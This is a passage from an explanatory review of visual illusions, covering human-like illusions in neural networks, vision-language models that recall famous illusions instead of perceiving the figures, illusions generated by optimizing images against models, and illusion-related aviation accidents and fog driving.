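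Small changes to the image or the network also changed the results. The noise-removing network no longer showed the dungeon effect when the squares were at least 8 pixels wide. In a deeper network, adding layers that merge neighbouring pixels reversed the effect in grey images. A network can therefore show the same illusion as people without processing images the same way. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) similarly warns that a network can be deceived by an illusion and still respond quite differently from people.

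In *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks* (2019), Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues looked for illusions in how networks trained on natural images internally represent the orientation of lines. They calculated the expected biases using Fisher information, which measures how precisely a representation distinguishes nearby values, and found illusions like those of people.

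Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, compared distances between codes instead. One of their tests was the Thatcher effect, in which flipping the eyes and mouth makes an upright face look grotesque but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. If a network shares this effect, its codes for the normal and altered faces should be farther apart when the faces are upright than when they are upside down.

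A network trained to recognize faces showed a strong Thatcher effect. A network with a similar design but trained on general objects showed it only weakly, in some intermediate layers, and an untrained network didn't show it at all. Experience with upright faces therefore seems to matter more than the design. The object-trained network also lacked several other properties of human vision, including the processing of three-dimensional shape. If Gregory is right that the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from a rule about depth, such a network might not have the illusion, or might have it for a different reason.

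Jacob and colleagues also show that an internal measure can mislead without controls. In monkey visual cortex, a cell's response to two objects together is typically the average of its responses to each one alone. The untrained network followed this rule perfectly, but only because it responded almost identically to every image.

### Motion adaptation in people, monkeys and networks

After watching a pattern drift in one direction for a long time, people see a still object as shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, tested whether this shift occurs in artificial networks and in macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area of the ventral pathway important for recognizing objects.

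The 22 human participants watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with 3-second top-ups later. They then saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. For the macaques, the researchers trained a decoder to read an object's position from IT activity recorded without adaptation. They then applied the same decoder, unchanged, to activity recorded after the animals had watched drifting stripes for 3 seconds.

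| | After rightward motion | After leftward motion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20° to the left | 0.13° to the right | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT | 0.71° to the left | 0.14° to the right | 0.84° |

A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees, so these shifts are small. Neither people nor macaques showed a systematic vertical shift, as expected after horizontal motion. Both human shifts were statistically significant, but in macaque IT only the shift after rightward motion was, so the macaque evidence for a change in the position code is clearer for rightward motion than for leftward.

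Ordinary image-recognition networks can't have this illusion, because they process each picture independently of the ones before it. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore made the units in five such networks weaken over time, at rates taken from the IT recordings. The difference between the two directions was still less than 0.002 degrees. They also tested two networks designed for video. The difference was 0.019 degrees, about 6% of the human value, in SlowFast, which combines information across frames, and close to zero in ConvRNN, whose recurrent connections feed activity back into the network.

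In the simple model of the waterfall illusion, the rock seems to move only if one detector weakens more than the other, which helps explain why weakening alone wasn't enough. Yakubovskaya and colleagues similarly conclude that it matters which units adapt and suggest that networks may need closer links between the processing of motion and form.

The position shift appeared when the researchers altered the networks' internal codes using a transformation calculated from the IT recordings. The networks' codes can therefore represent the shift, but this doesn't show how a network could develop it, because the transformation came from brains that already had the effect. The study tested only two video networks, and neither was the frame-predicting network that reproduced the rotating snakes illusion.

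### Image generators

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. It can also run in reverse, gradually turning a picture into noise. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a model in reverse on two identical grey squares, one on a white background and one on black. Partway through, the square on black was brighter than the square on white, which is also how people see them. The researchers argue that the model pulls unusual images towards the statistics of natural ones, and that human vision may do something similar.

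Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, used 35 colour illusions to compare six models trained to remove noise with three trained for other tasks. In each noise-removing model, some layers responded differently to two regions of the same colour. The effect was weaker in the other models, which suggests that the training task matters more than the architecture.

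In one model, Ranka and Chopra switched off 140 sensitive channels (groups of units that detect the same feature) in one layer. This reduced the difference in a later layer by 44%, compared with 5% for 140 random channels. When they chose the channels using some images and tested them on others, the typical reduction fell to about 22%. Inserting the illusion's internal activity while the model processed a normal picture didn't measurably change the output pixels. They call these activity patterns "perceptual phantoms" because tests of the output would miss them.

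It's less certain that these codes represent how the colours look. The two regions have different surroundings, and a channel could respond to the surroundings without representing a change in the region's colour. The control images don't rule this out because they replace the surroundings with plain white. A decoder trained on real colour differences would be a better test.

An untrained version of one model again shows why this control is important. Its response to some size illusions correlated strongly with the strength of the illusion (about 0.95), but the direction of the effect depended on the model's random starting values.

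In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested 25 image and video generators by measuring how accurately they removed noise from pictures. Generators should make larger errors on pictures that are less typical of their training data. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down increased the error much more for upright faces than for inverted ones, so the generators showed the Thatcher effect. In the best-performing generator, the increase for each pair of pictures correlated at 0.84 with the drop in how natural people found the face.

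The best correlation for scenes with inconsistent lighting was lower, at 0.64. Models responded much as people did to misplaced shadows, but less so to reflections of the wrong colour. Fukiage compared pictures with nearly the same content because the raw error can be misleading. For example, removing an object's shadow can reduce the error while making the scene less realistic.

### The control-image problem in vision-language models

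Vision-language models learn from both images and text, and the text includes many explanations of famous illusions. A model that answers "the lines look different but are the same length" may be repeating one of these explanations. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested this with pictures that resemble famous illusions but don't deceive anyone, such as a Müller-Lyer figure with obviously unequal lines or an ordinary duck.

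The three models that best recognized real illusions, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, also mistook most of these pictures for illusions. Calling the picture a visual illusion in the question made their answers worse. They even reported illusions in some of the control images, which Ullman simplified to check that the models could answer the basic questions.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked both models and people how a figure *appears* and what it *actually* contains. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the real illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then tested each model on fake versions of the illusions it had passed. In these versions, the apparent difference was real.

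| | Both answers correct | Only the "appears" answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0% | 94% |
| People | 100% | 0% |

The models typically answered that one circle appeared bigger but both were actually the same size, as if describing the original illusion. Memory may not fully explain these answers. On the matching control images without inducers, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 52% of the time, but Claude 3.5 only 12%. Claude may have generally tended to answer "same", or may not have measured the shapes well.

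Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions and on altered versions with different correct answers. GPT-5 answered 91.7% of the originals correctly but 4.5% of the altered versions. Without the inducers (the elements that cause the illusion), its accuracy was 96.6% on the originals and 52.2% on the altered versions. The drop was therefore 1.97 times as large with the inducers (87.3 percentage points) as without them (44.3).

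Sun and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that a model's remembered answers override what is in the picture. This is plausible for GPT-5, but inducers could also make real differences harder to measure. Sun and colleagues conclude that models fail for different reasons. Some smaller Qwen models had ratios well below 1, which suggests they had trouble seeing the differences even without the inducers.

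### New drawings and eight levels of instruction

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested newer models on newly drawn figures. Each of 25 illusions had a normal version, a version with reversed inducers and a control version without the inducers. Each version had four drawings with different colours, sizes and layouts, for 300 images in total.

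Watanabe asked about every image with eight levels of instruction. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they were as follows.

| Level | What the model was told | What it was asked |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The line that normally looks shorter is slightly longer | Which line looks longer |
| Neutral | Nothing | Which line looks longer |
| Warning | Appearances can fool you | Which line looks longer |
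| Physical fact | Nothing | Which line is actually longer |
| Illusion | This is an illusion | Which line looks longer |
| Kind | This is an illusion of length | Which line looks longer |
| Name | This is the Müller-Lyer illusion | Which line looks longer |
| Truth | The lines are the same length | Which line looks longer |

Three wordings of each instruction and 16 repeats brought the total to 115,200 questions. Watanabe asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with its thinking mode on and off, all of these questions and collected 460,800 answers.

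Some instructions used the phrase "Even so, which line looks longer?", which encourages a model to choose a line instead of answering "same". A model might also prefer a particular answer, such as "top". For the 13 illusions that compare two sides, Watanabe therefore ignored "same" answers and calculated the direction of the rest:

D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

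A model that always answers "top" agrees with the illusion half the time, because the top line looks longer in the normal figure and the bottom line looks longer in the reversed one. Its D is therefore 0.5. A model whose answers always match the illusion has a D of 1.

The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. A model that reports a triangle in 95% of both sets of images scores zero. Watanabe called an effect "stimulus-driven" if the 95% confidence interval was entirely above 0.5 for D, or entirely above zero for the yes-or-no score. The values of D in the table are averages across illusions.

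| | Haiku | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers after being told the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| D after being told the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Stimulus-driven effects after being told the truth | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking still chose the illusion side in 85% of the answers that named a side. Telling a model that the figure was an illusion, or naming the illusion, didn't reduce the illusion answers either. Among the questions about appearance, only the one with a warning reduced them, especially when the models were thinking. But both models could almost always report the physical fact when asked for it.

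Sonnet also resisted the false fact on illusion images, but on control images, when it chose a side, it named the one given in the false fact 84% of the time.

For four figures, the models gave the illusion answer for nearly all the control images too. They reported a spiral in a version of the Fraser spiral without the twist that causes the illusion, a triangle in a Kanizsa figure whose corner pieces faced outwards, and movement in control versions of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna–Brelstaff rings. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' thinking showed them naming the illusion and its typical answer before they responded.

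The models also answered "it rotates" for the control version of the rotating snakes. When asked which way the real illusion turned, Sonnet with thinking almost always gave the correct direction, but Haiku gave the same direction regardless of the pattern. Recognizing the figure was therefore enough to produce the answer "it rotates", but Sonnet also used the order of the light and dark segments to determine the direction.

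The Ponzo figure, one of the best-known illusions, had no stimulus-driven effect on Sonnet. This might be because the drawing produces only a weak illusion. When Shinozaki and colleagues tested their own Ponzo drawing on people, only about 29% saw the lines as different lengths, so the researchers removed it from their study. Watanabe didn't test any drawings on people, so it's unclear how well each one would fool them.

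### What a shared illusion would show

A network might give the same wrong answer as people for three main reasons. It might have learned from similar images, copied human descriptions or used similar computations.

Copying can't explain the results from the video-prediction and noise-removing networks, because they didn't learn from text. A good explanation for many of these results is that the networks and people see similar images, especially since training on faces strengthened the Thatcher effect. The evidence that they use similar computations is weaker. Changing a few layers could reverse a brightness illusion, so a match on one figure doesn't show that a network works like human vision. The evidence would be more convincing if a network reproduced how an illusion changes with size, contrast and other features without being designed to do so.

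There is still a serious possibility that vision-language models are copying human answers. Reversing the fins rules out a fixed preference for "top", but a model could recognize the figure, find the line with spreading fins and give the usual human answer. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't distinguish this from an illusion that persists despite knowledge.

The models' accuracy about the physical facts doesn't settle the question either. Their internal codes may be unaffected by the inducers, or they may recognize the figure and repeat the standard answer that its lines are equal. One test would be to keep the fins, vary the lines' lengths, ask which line is *actually* longer and measure the model's point of subjective equality, as researchers do with people. If it differed from true equality, the fins would have affected the measurement. Watanabe included real differences of 10%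 only in control images without inducers, where Sonnet detected them almost every time.

### Why lacking an illusion is not greater accuracy

A system can avoid an illusion because it can't do the task that causes the illusion. A program that copied every pixel would never change the shade of a grey patch, but it would also leave all the noise in a photograph. An image-recognition network with no memory has no motion aftereffect, but it also lacks the increased sensitivity that adaptation can provide.

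A system can also be right for the wrong reason. A model that answered "same" to every question would score 100% on the original illusions, so GPT-5's 91.7% is not evidence that it sees them more accurately than humans do. GPT-5 averages about 48% across the original and altered versions.

The best evidence that removing an illusion can worsen a network's performance comes from *Recurrent neural circuits for contour detection* (2020). A network trained to find the outlines of objects in photographs developed the tilt illusion without being trained to. When the researchers trained it further to judge the central stripes correctly, it became significantly worse at finding outlines. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training caused no such decline. However, another outline-finding network in the 2020 study had no tilt illusion, so finding outlines doesn't require it.

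Some illusions may be useful even to experts. Yang and colleagues describe Mach bands, which exaggerate the contrast at the border between light and dark areas and can help radiologists notice faint boundaries in scans. An AI system that measured every grey value correctly would need another way to make those boundaries stand out.

Artificial networks don't necessarily need to have every human illusion. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), which covers the motion-adaptation study, suggests that AI systems need computations like those behind the illusion to work safely and intuitively with people, but the study didn't test this. A robot handing someone a cup might benefit from predicting that the person will misjudge the cup's position, but it would still need to know where the cup is.

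## Illusions generated by optimizing images against models

A network that reproduces a human illusion can also help researchers find new ones. A computer can test many images on the network and keep those that cause the largest errors, so people only have to look at the selected images. Attackers find adversarial examples in much the same way, whereas people drew the classic illusions by hand or found them by chance. If a search against a model can produce images that deceive people, this difference in method has more to do with the tools available than with human vision.

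### The general method

The search has four steps:

1. Choose a model of vision that makes the same error as people on known illusions.
2. Define a score that rises with the size of the model's error.
3. Change the image to raise the score, either by following the gradient or by trying random changes and keeping the best.
4. Show the results to people, along with control images that should look normal.

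The last step is essential because people may not share the model's errors. The model is only a substitute for the viewer, like the copy an attacker trains when a commercial classifier's inner workings are secret.

*Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* explains the second and third steps with a thermometer. Suppose summer highs in San Francisco average 70°F with a standard deviation of 5, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 2. A Bayesian observer who reads 100°F should estimate about 95.9°F, because such hot days are rare. To find the reading that would make the observer estimate 100°F, a program starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to shrink the gap between the observer's estimate and 100, eventually reaching 104.8°F. A search for illusions works the same way, with an image in place of the reading and the model's estimate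 of the scene in place of the observer's estimate of the temperature.

The same researchers used this method to make their ambiguous pictures of coloured erasers. They ran the search 30 times, and most runs produced one of three types of picture. They showed two examples of each type to 60 people, of whom 35 passed the attention checks. People's colour choices for the erasers were similar in the control images but varied widely in hue in the generated ones. The study did not compare the pictures with the original dress photograph, so it's unclear which divides people more.

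The researchers also searched for three-dimensional faces whose expression seems to change when the light moves to the opposite side. Only about 10 of 100 runs produced a face that convinced the researchers, and they did not test the faces on other people. The most common problem was that the model correctly identified expressions in strange lighting that would mislead a person, so the search missed illusions.

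### Evolving patterns that seem to move

In *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021) searched for motion illusions with the type of video-prediction network that had reproduced the rotating snakes illusion. Their program, EIGen, starts with five families of ten small pattern-drawing networks. It randomly changes them, keeps the best in each family and repeats. Every pattern fills a set of concentric rings, and neighbouring rings run in opposite directions.

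To score a pattern, EIGen gives the prediction network repeated copies of it, as in the rotating snakes test. If parts of the predicted frame have shifted, the program draws an arrow for each shift. It discards implausibly long arrows and gives a score of zero to any pattern with fewer than 24 arrows left. For the rest,

score = 0.7 × alignment + 0.3 × strength

where alignment measures how well the arrows agree in direction, and strength depends mostly on their length. Both have a maximum of 1, and the search stops when the score reaches 0.8. A pattern with perfectly aligned arrows needs a strength of only one third to reach this, whereas strong motion with no alignment scores at most 0.3.

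Sinapayen and Watanabe found this formula by trial and error. Earlier versions of the score produced patterns for which the network predicted motion, but neither the researchers nor the people they asked informally saw any. One of these patterns had many arrows with no clear direction. The researchers can't explain why alignment matters to people when the network predicts motion with or without it. Backus and Oruç's experiment suggests a reason, because the motion in their patterns almost disappeared when every other element pointed the opposite way.

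The search also produced illusions that people had already designed. One was a version of the 1979 Fraser–Wilcox illusion, in which repeated gradients from light to dark seem to drift. When limited to pure black and white, the search always ended with a pattern like Kitaoka's "medaka school".

In March 2025, 293 people rated the motion in ten images from 0 to 5. Eight images came from EIGen, including a control, and the other two were the rotating snakes and a Fraser–Wilcox figure. The researchers divided each person's ratings by that person's highest rating. The median was 1 for the rotating snakes and 0.25 for the Fraser–Wilcox figure. The medians for the two best generated patterns, both black and white, were between these values. The median for the generated colour patterns was 0, although about a third of people saw some motion in them.

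The network often predicted the wrong kind of motion. When it predicted that a pattern would expand or shrink, people mostly saw rotation, with one exception.

Apart from the control and the medaka pattern, the researchers used the first images that passed the threshold instead of choosing the ones that looked best. This makes the test fairer, but human vision still guided the search, because the researchers had adjusted the score to favour what worked on people. The rings also resemble those of the rotating snakes. The results show that a computer can find motion illusions with human help, though none as strong as Kitaoka's.

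### Generating colour and brightness illusions

For brightness illusions, the score can be the difference that a model introduces between two identical grey patches. *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* trains one network to draw backgrounds that make this difference large, while a second network rewards backgrounds that resemble real textures or photographs.

Without the reward for realistic backgrounds, the search turned every image into nearly the same figure, with one patch on white and the other on black. This is the textbook contrast illusion, which scientists already knew in the nineteenth century. With the reward, the search produced varied backgrounds but weaker illusions.

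Ten people looked at 100 of these images and said which patch was lighter, or that they saw no difference. The images came from searches that used one of two models. Half used RestoreNet, a network trained to remove noise and blur, and half used ODOG, a model vision scientists designed to imitate how people see brightness.

| Model behind the score | Intended patch looked lighter | No difference | Other patch looked lighter |
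|---|---|---|---|
| ODOG | 71.2% | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| RestoreNet | 67.8% | 24.0% | 8.2% |

Overall, people chose the intended patch about nine times as often as the other one. The experiment didn't include the textbook figure, so it can't show how much weaker the illusion became in exchange for variety. The same method was less successful at making one striped patch seem to have more contrast than another. With stripes at 45 degrees, the search produced the expected kind of background, but the effect was too weak for people to see.

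Hirsch and Tal, in *Color Visual Illusions*, started with existing photographs instead of drawing new backgrounds. They trained a reversible network that converts each 16-by-16-pixel patch of a photograph into a list of numbers. Each number z follows a bell curve centred on zero, so values near zero are more typical of natural scenes. The program changes each number with the rule

z′ = z − η · z · e^(−z²/2)

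and then runs the network backwards to get a new patch. If z is 1, setting η to 0.6 moves it to 0.64, which makes the patch more typical. Setting η to −0.8 moves it to 1.49, which makes the patch less typical. The program makes one version of the photograph with more typical surroundings and another with less typical ones, but leaves a chosen region unchanged in both. That region should then look different in the two versions.

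This method relies on the theory that people judge a colour by how common it is in similar surroundings, and it doesn't measure the illusion as it changes the picture. Hirsch and Tal show readers examples but don't report a test on human observers, so the strength of the effect is unknown.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues generated whole scenes with a diffusion model. The user writes a description of the scene, chooses where two identical patches should go and sets the colour that each patch should *appear* to have. At every step, the program adjusts the half-finished picture to reduce

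L = 0.5 × L_illusion + 1.0 × L_similarity

The first term measures how far each patch's average colour in the half-finished picture is from its intended appearance. The second keeps the patches from looking out of place. At the end, the program pastes in two patches with identical pixel values.

Fifteen people saw 40 of these pictures and 40 control images, and said whether the two patches in each were identical. They called the patches different in 64% of the illusion pictures and 13% of the controls, so the illusions clearly worked, though not every time. The test didn't measure how different the patches looked or compare the pictures with hand-made illusions.

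### Pictures that change when flipped or seen from afar

Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, used a diffusion model to make pictures that show one thing upright and another upside down. Ordinarily, one text description guides the model's estimate of the noise to remove at each step. To make a picture with two readings, the program makes two estimates. One estimate uses the upright picture and the first description, such as "rabbit". For the other, the program flips the picture, uses the second description, and flips the resulting estimate back. It then averages the two:

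ε̃ = ½ [ε(x, y₁) + v⁻¹(ε(v(x), y₂))]

Here x is the half-finished picture, y₁ and y₂ are the descriptions, ε is the model's noise estimate, and v flips the picture. If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.6 and 0.2, the program uses their average, 0.4. Each step therefore moves the picture partly towards both descriptions, which favours shapes that fit both. In a picture that can be seen three ways, a teddy bear's nose is also a rabbit's eye and a rock in a waterfall.

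Averaging works only if the transformed noise still looks like the noise the model learned to remove. Flipping a picture, shuffling its pixels or inverting its colours meets this condition, but multiplying the colours by a constant makes the noise stronger or weaker. When Geng and his co-authors tried this to recreate the dress, the pictures came out covered in spots. They suggest that the model treated some of the rescaled noise as part of the picture.

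*Visual Anagrams* tested 950 pictures, designed to show a different subject when turned upside down, with CLIP, a model that relates images to text, but didn't test any on people. The paper describes its method as a way to make adversarial examples against humans. That description is doubtful, because someone who sees a rabbit in one orientation and a waterfall in the other isn't wrong about either. The pictures are more like the duck-rabbit, which can be seen as either animal, than the Müller-Lyer figure, which makes equal lines look unequal.

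In *Factorized Diffusion*, Geng, Park and Owens (2024) made pictures that change with viewing distance. The program again makes two noise estimates, but it takes only the blurry part of one and the fine detail of the other and adds them. People notice the detail up close, but from far away they can't see it, so the blurry image dominates.

The researchers showed 77 people eight of these pictures next to ones that Oliva and colleagues made in 2006 by combining two separate images. People consistently preferred the new pictures, both for overall quality and for how well they matched the descriptions. But the study didn't measure how completely a picture's appearance changed with distance, so it doesn't show that the new illusions are stronger. CLIP's average scores were only slightly higher for the new pictures. For the image meant to be visible from afar, the older picture scored higher in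 four of the eight pairs.

More recent work focuses on making the two readings fit together. *Diffusion-based Visual Anagram as Multi-task Learning* (2024) treats the readings as separate tasks that the program must balance. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) reports that the descriptions can still pull the picture towards conflicting shapes and weaken each other's meaning, especially in faster models that use few steps.

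### High scores without an illusion

In 2018, Williams and Yampolskiy collected a dataset of optical illusions and trained a generative network to produce new ones. According to *Color Visual Illusions*, the results didn't fool people. Williams had predicted this difficulty. *Adversarial Examples for human vision*, his earlier paper, notes that a successful face generator was trained on 30,000 images, while probably only a few thousand static illusions exist, perhaps of fewer than a hundred kinds.

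Another problem, besides the lack of data, was that training on examples rewards a network for producing images that resemble illusions, whether or not they deceive anyone. Resemblance is not enough because two grey patches can look different on one background and identical on a very similar one. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a specified target region where the illusion should occur.

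Using a vision-language model to score images could cause a similar problem. The models Watanabe tested also reported illusions in some control images, so a search that relied on their answers could produce drawings that resemble famous illusions but create no illusion for human viewers.

*Visual Anagrams* includes a more extreme case, in which the second picture appears only after a random mathematical transformation mixes thousands of numbers representing the image. The resulting pictures still roughly matched both descriptions. But viewers cannot perform that transformation by turning the page or stepping back, so the hidden picture does not work as an illusion for people.

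### Visible designs and missing gradients

These computer searches resemble attacks on classifiers in how they find images, but none of them limited the total change to a small budget, as those attacks usually do. EIGen creates bold patterns, and the diffusion methods create whole pictures. Hirsch and Tal's method is the closest to an ordinary perturbation because it begins with a photograph, but it changes the colours and contrast of everything around the chosen region. The subtle perturbations that influence people came from attacks on image classifiers, and their effects were much weaker.

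The main obstacle is that nobody can calculate a gradient through a human observer. In principle, researchers could estimate one by changing each pixel in turn and remeasuring the illusion, but an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels would require 600,000 measurements. At one minute each, a single step of the search would take more than a year without breaks, and the effect of one pixel would usually be too small to measure.

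A substitute model avoids this problem, but the search can then find only illusions that the model shares with people. The model also has to suit the search method. The Bayesian program that made the eraser pictures can't yet generate a new version of Rubin's vase, because its gradient-based search needs quantities that change smoothly, and the choice between "vase" and "faces" is discrete.

Researchers could also optimize illusions directly against people's responses by varying a few features instead of every pixel. Watanabe has released code that draws 25 illusions from adjustable settings, such as the length and angle of the Müller-Lyer fins. With five settings, estimating a gradient would take six measurements, one for the starting figure and one for each change. Researchers could find stronger versions of the Müller-Lyer figure this way, much as Kitaoka did with motion illusions, but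 they could not find kinds of illusion that the settings can't produce.

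## Illusions that cause accidents and illusions used as camouflage

Borji claims that illusions do people very little harm. This is easiest to check where people judge distance, angle or speed by eye in a fast vehicle. Sometimes the surroundings mislead them by chance, as when a pilot approaches a runway across dark ground. People also create misleading images on purpose, as the British navy did in 1917 when it painted ships to deceive submarine crews. OpenAI's definition of an adversarial example requires an attacker, so it includes the painted ships but not the dark ground, even though the dark ground can be just as dangerous.

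### Night approaches over dark ground

An airliner usually descends towards a runway at an angle of about 3 degrees. In daylight, the pilot can judge this angle from the texture of the ground and the horizon. If the ground is level, the angle between the horizon and the near end of the runway equals the angle of descent. At night, over water or unlit land, the pilot may see only the runway lights, which form a very thin trapezoid. These approaches became known as "black hole" approaches after several early jet accidents (*Escape from the Black Hole*, 2001).

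In the late 1960s, Conrad Kraft and colleagues at Boeing asked experienced pilots to fly simulated approaches over dark ground towards a lit city. With no altimeter to check, the pilots tended to fly too low without realizing it, and they flew lower still when the city sloped upwards. Kraft suggested that pilots unintentionally keep the lights at a constant visual angle.

Suppose a runway is 2,500 metres long and a pilot starts 10 km away on the correct path, a straight 3-degree descent. From there, the runway spans 0.6 degrees of the pilot's view from its near end to its far end. If the pilot stays on the correct path, this span grows to 1 degree at 5 km away. A pilot who keeps it at 0.6 degrees flies a curve that drops below the correct path.

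| Distance to runway | Height on a 3-degree path | Height if the span stays at 0.6 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 524 m | 524 m |
| 5 km | 262 m | 157 m |
| 2 km | 105 m | 38 m |
| 1 km | 52 m | 15 m |

Pilots might also misjudge the angle of their approach. *Runway Image Shape as a Cue for Judgment of Approach Angle* describes an earlier experiment in which pilots overestimated the angle of simulated approaches. A pilot who mistakes a 2-degree path for the correct 3-degree one will stay on it. Researchers still disagree about the cause. A more recent hypothesis is that pilots use the edges of the runway to judge where the invisible horizon is, and misjudge it.

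### Unusual runways and false horizons

A runway's shape can mislead pilots even when they see it clearly. From a given distance, the height of its image relative to its width is roughly proportional to

(runway length / runway width) × tan(approach angle)

A pilot who is used to runways of one shape can therefore misjudge the approach angle when landing on a runway of a different shape. Slope can also mislead the pilot. If the runway rises by 1 degree, a pilot on a correct 3-degree path sees its surface at 4 degrees, as if the approach were too steep. The table shows what happens if a pilot judges the angle only by the runway's shape and expects a level runway 45 metres wide.

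| Runway | Angle that the correct path seems to have | Angle the pilot flies instead | Height 2 km away (should be 105 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes up by 1 degree | 4° | 2° | 70 m |
| Slopes down by 1 degree | 2° | 4° | 140 m |
| 60 m wide | 2.25° | 4° | 140 m |
| 30 m wide | 4.5° | 2° | 70 m |

An unusually wide runway makes pilots fly too high, so they may land hard or too far along the runway. Narrow or upward-sloping runways are more dangerous because they make pilots fly too low.

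A sloping layer of cloud or a line of lights along a coast can look like the horizon. A pilot who aligns the wings with this false horizon will bank the aircraft, tilting it sideways, and turn without meaning to. At 70 metres per second, a bank of 5 degrees turns the aircraft by about 42 degrees in a minute.

Other illusions in flight come from the inner ear and would occur with the eyes closed. The inner ear can't distinguish acceleration from tilt, so when an aircraft speeds up by 2 metres per second every second, the pilot can feel that its nose has risen by about 11 degrees and may push it down. Accident statistics often combine these illusions with visual ones. According to a Flight Safety Foundation briefing on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, disorientation or visual illusion helped cause 21% (about 16) of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents between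 1984 and 1997. The figure doesn't show how many involved vision alone.

### The Tallahassee crash and the value of instruments

At about 5:37 a.m. on July 26, 2002, a FedEx Boeing 727 cargo plane hit trees short of Runway 09 at Tallahassee, Florida. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Freighter Strikes Trees During Nighttime ‘Black-hole’ Approach* (2005), the crash seriously injured all three crew members, and the impact and fire destroyed the aircraft.

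In its official report, *Collision With Trees on Final Approach, Federal Express Flight 1478* (2004), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the captain and first officer's failure to establish and maintain a proper descent path. Contributing factors were the two pilots' fatigue, their failure to follow company procedures, poor monitoring by the captain and flight engineer, and the first officer's colour vision deficiency.

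The runway did have a precision approach path indicator (PAPI), a row of four lights that each look white from above a set angle and red from below it. Two white and two red lights mean the aircraft is on the correct path, while four red lights mean it is far too low. AIN's *NTSB Wants FAA Color-vision Screening Tightened* (2007) quotes the investigators' conclusion that these lights were the only reliable guide to the descent path in the dark surroundings. But the first officer, who was flying, had a severe colour vision deficiency that could make red, green and white hard to tell apart.

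The crew could also have landed on Runway 27. Defense Daily's *Safety board calls for improved color vision tests and pilot screening* reports that the wind was negligible and that Runway 27 had an instrument landing system, but the first officer wanted a more direct approach to Runway 09.

The listed causes don't include an illusion, and the crash doesn't prove that one occurred. Fatigue and poor monitoring could have let the aircraft sink even if the runway had looked normal. But the dark ground removed the cues that might have revealed the error, and the crew missed the warning from the lights. The aids that pilots use counter different errors.

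| Aid | How it works | What it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Approach lights | Rows and crossbars of lights in front of the runway show its direction and a level line | False horizons and, partly, the lack of visible ground |
| PAPI | Colours show the angle of approach | Paths that are too low or too high, whatever the runway's shape |
| Instrument landing system | Radio beams mark the correct path, and a cockpit display shows deviations from it | The same errors, including in cloud |
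| Altimeter and distance readings | A 3-degree path loses about 52 metres of height per kilometre | The same errors |
| Attitude indicator | A display driven by gyroscopes shows the aircraft's tilt | False horizons and inner-ear illusions |

Training can teach pilots to recognize in advance the conditions that make a dark approach misleading, choose a runway with guidance, and follow the instruments when the view doesn't match them. It probably won't make the approach look right, because knowing about an illusion usually doesn't change how things look. Transport Canada's *Hazards Associated with Flying at Night* warns that pilots' awareness of these hazards is still very low.

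In a review of accidents from 1980 to 1996, Khatwa and Helmreich found that over 75% of approach and landing accidents happened when precision guidance was unavailable or the crew didn't use it. This is consistent with guidance preventing accidents but doesn't prove it, because airports without guidance may also have worse terrain or be used by less experienced crews.

### Speed in fog

Moving patterns look slower at low contrast, as the slow-speed prior predicts, and researchers used this to explain why people drive too fast in fog. But real fog reduces contrast much more for distant objects than for near ones. Most experiments had reduced it equally everywhere, as a dirty windscreen would.

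*Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) compared foggy scenes with uniformly faded ones of the same overall contrast, in a driving simulator with a screen that filled almost the entire visual field. Twelve experienced drivers judged which of two scenes was moving faster, and these judgements gave the speed at which a foggy or faded scene seemed to match a clear one. Ten other drivers then tried to drive at speeds they had practised in clear conditions. The table gives averages for target speeds of 40, 60 and 90 km/h.

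| Visibility | Speed that looked equal to the clear scene | Speed people drove |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate uniform fading | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Severe uniform fading | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

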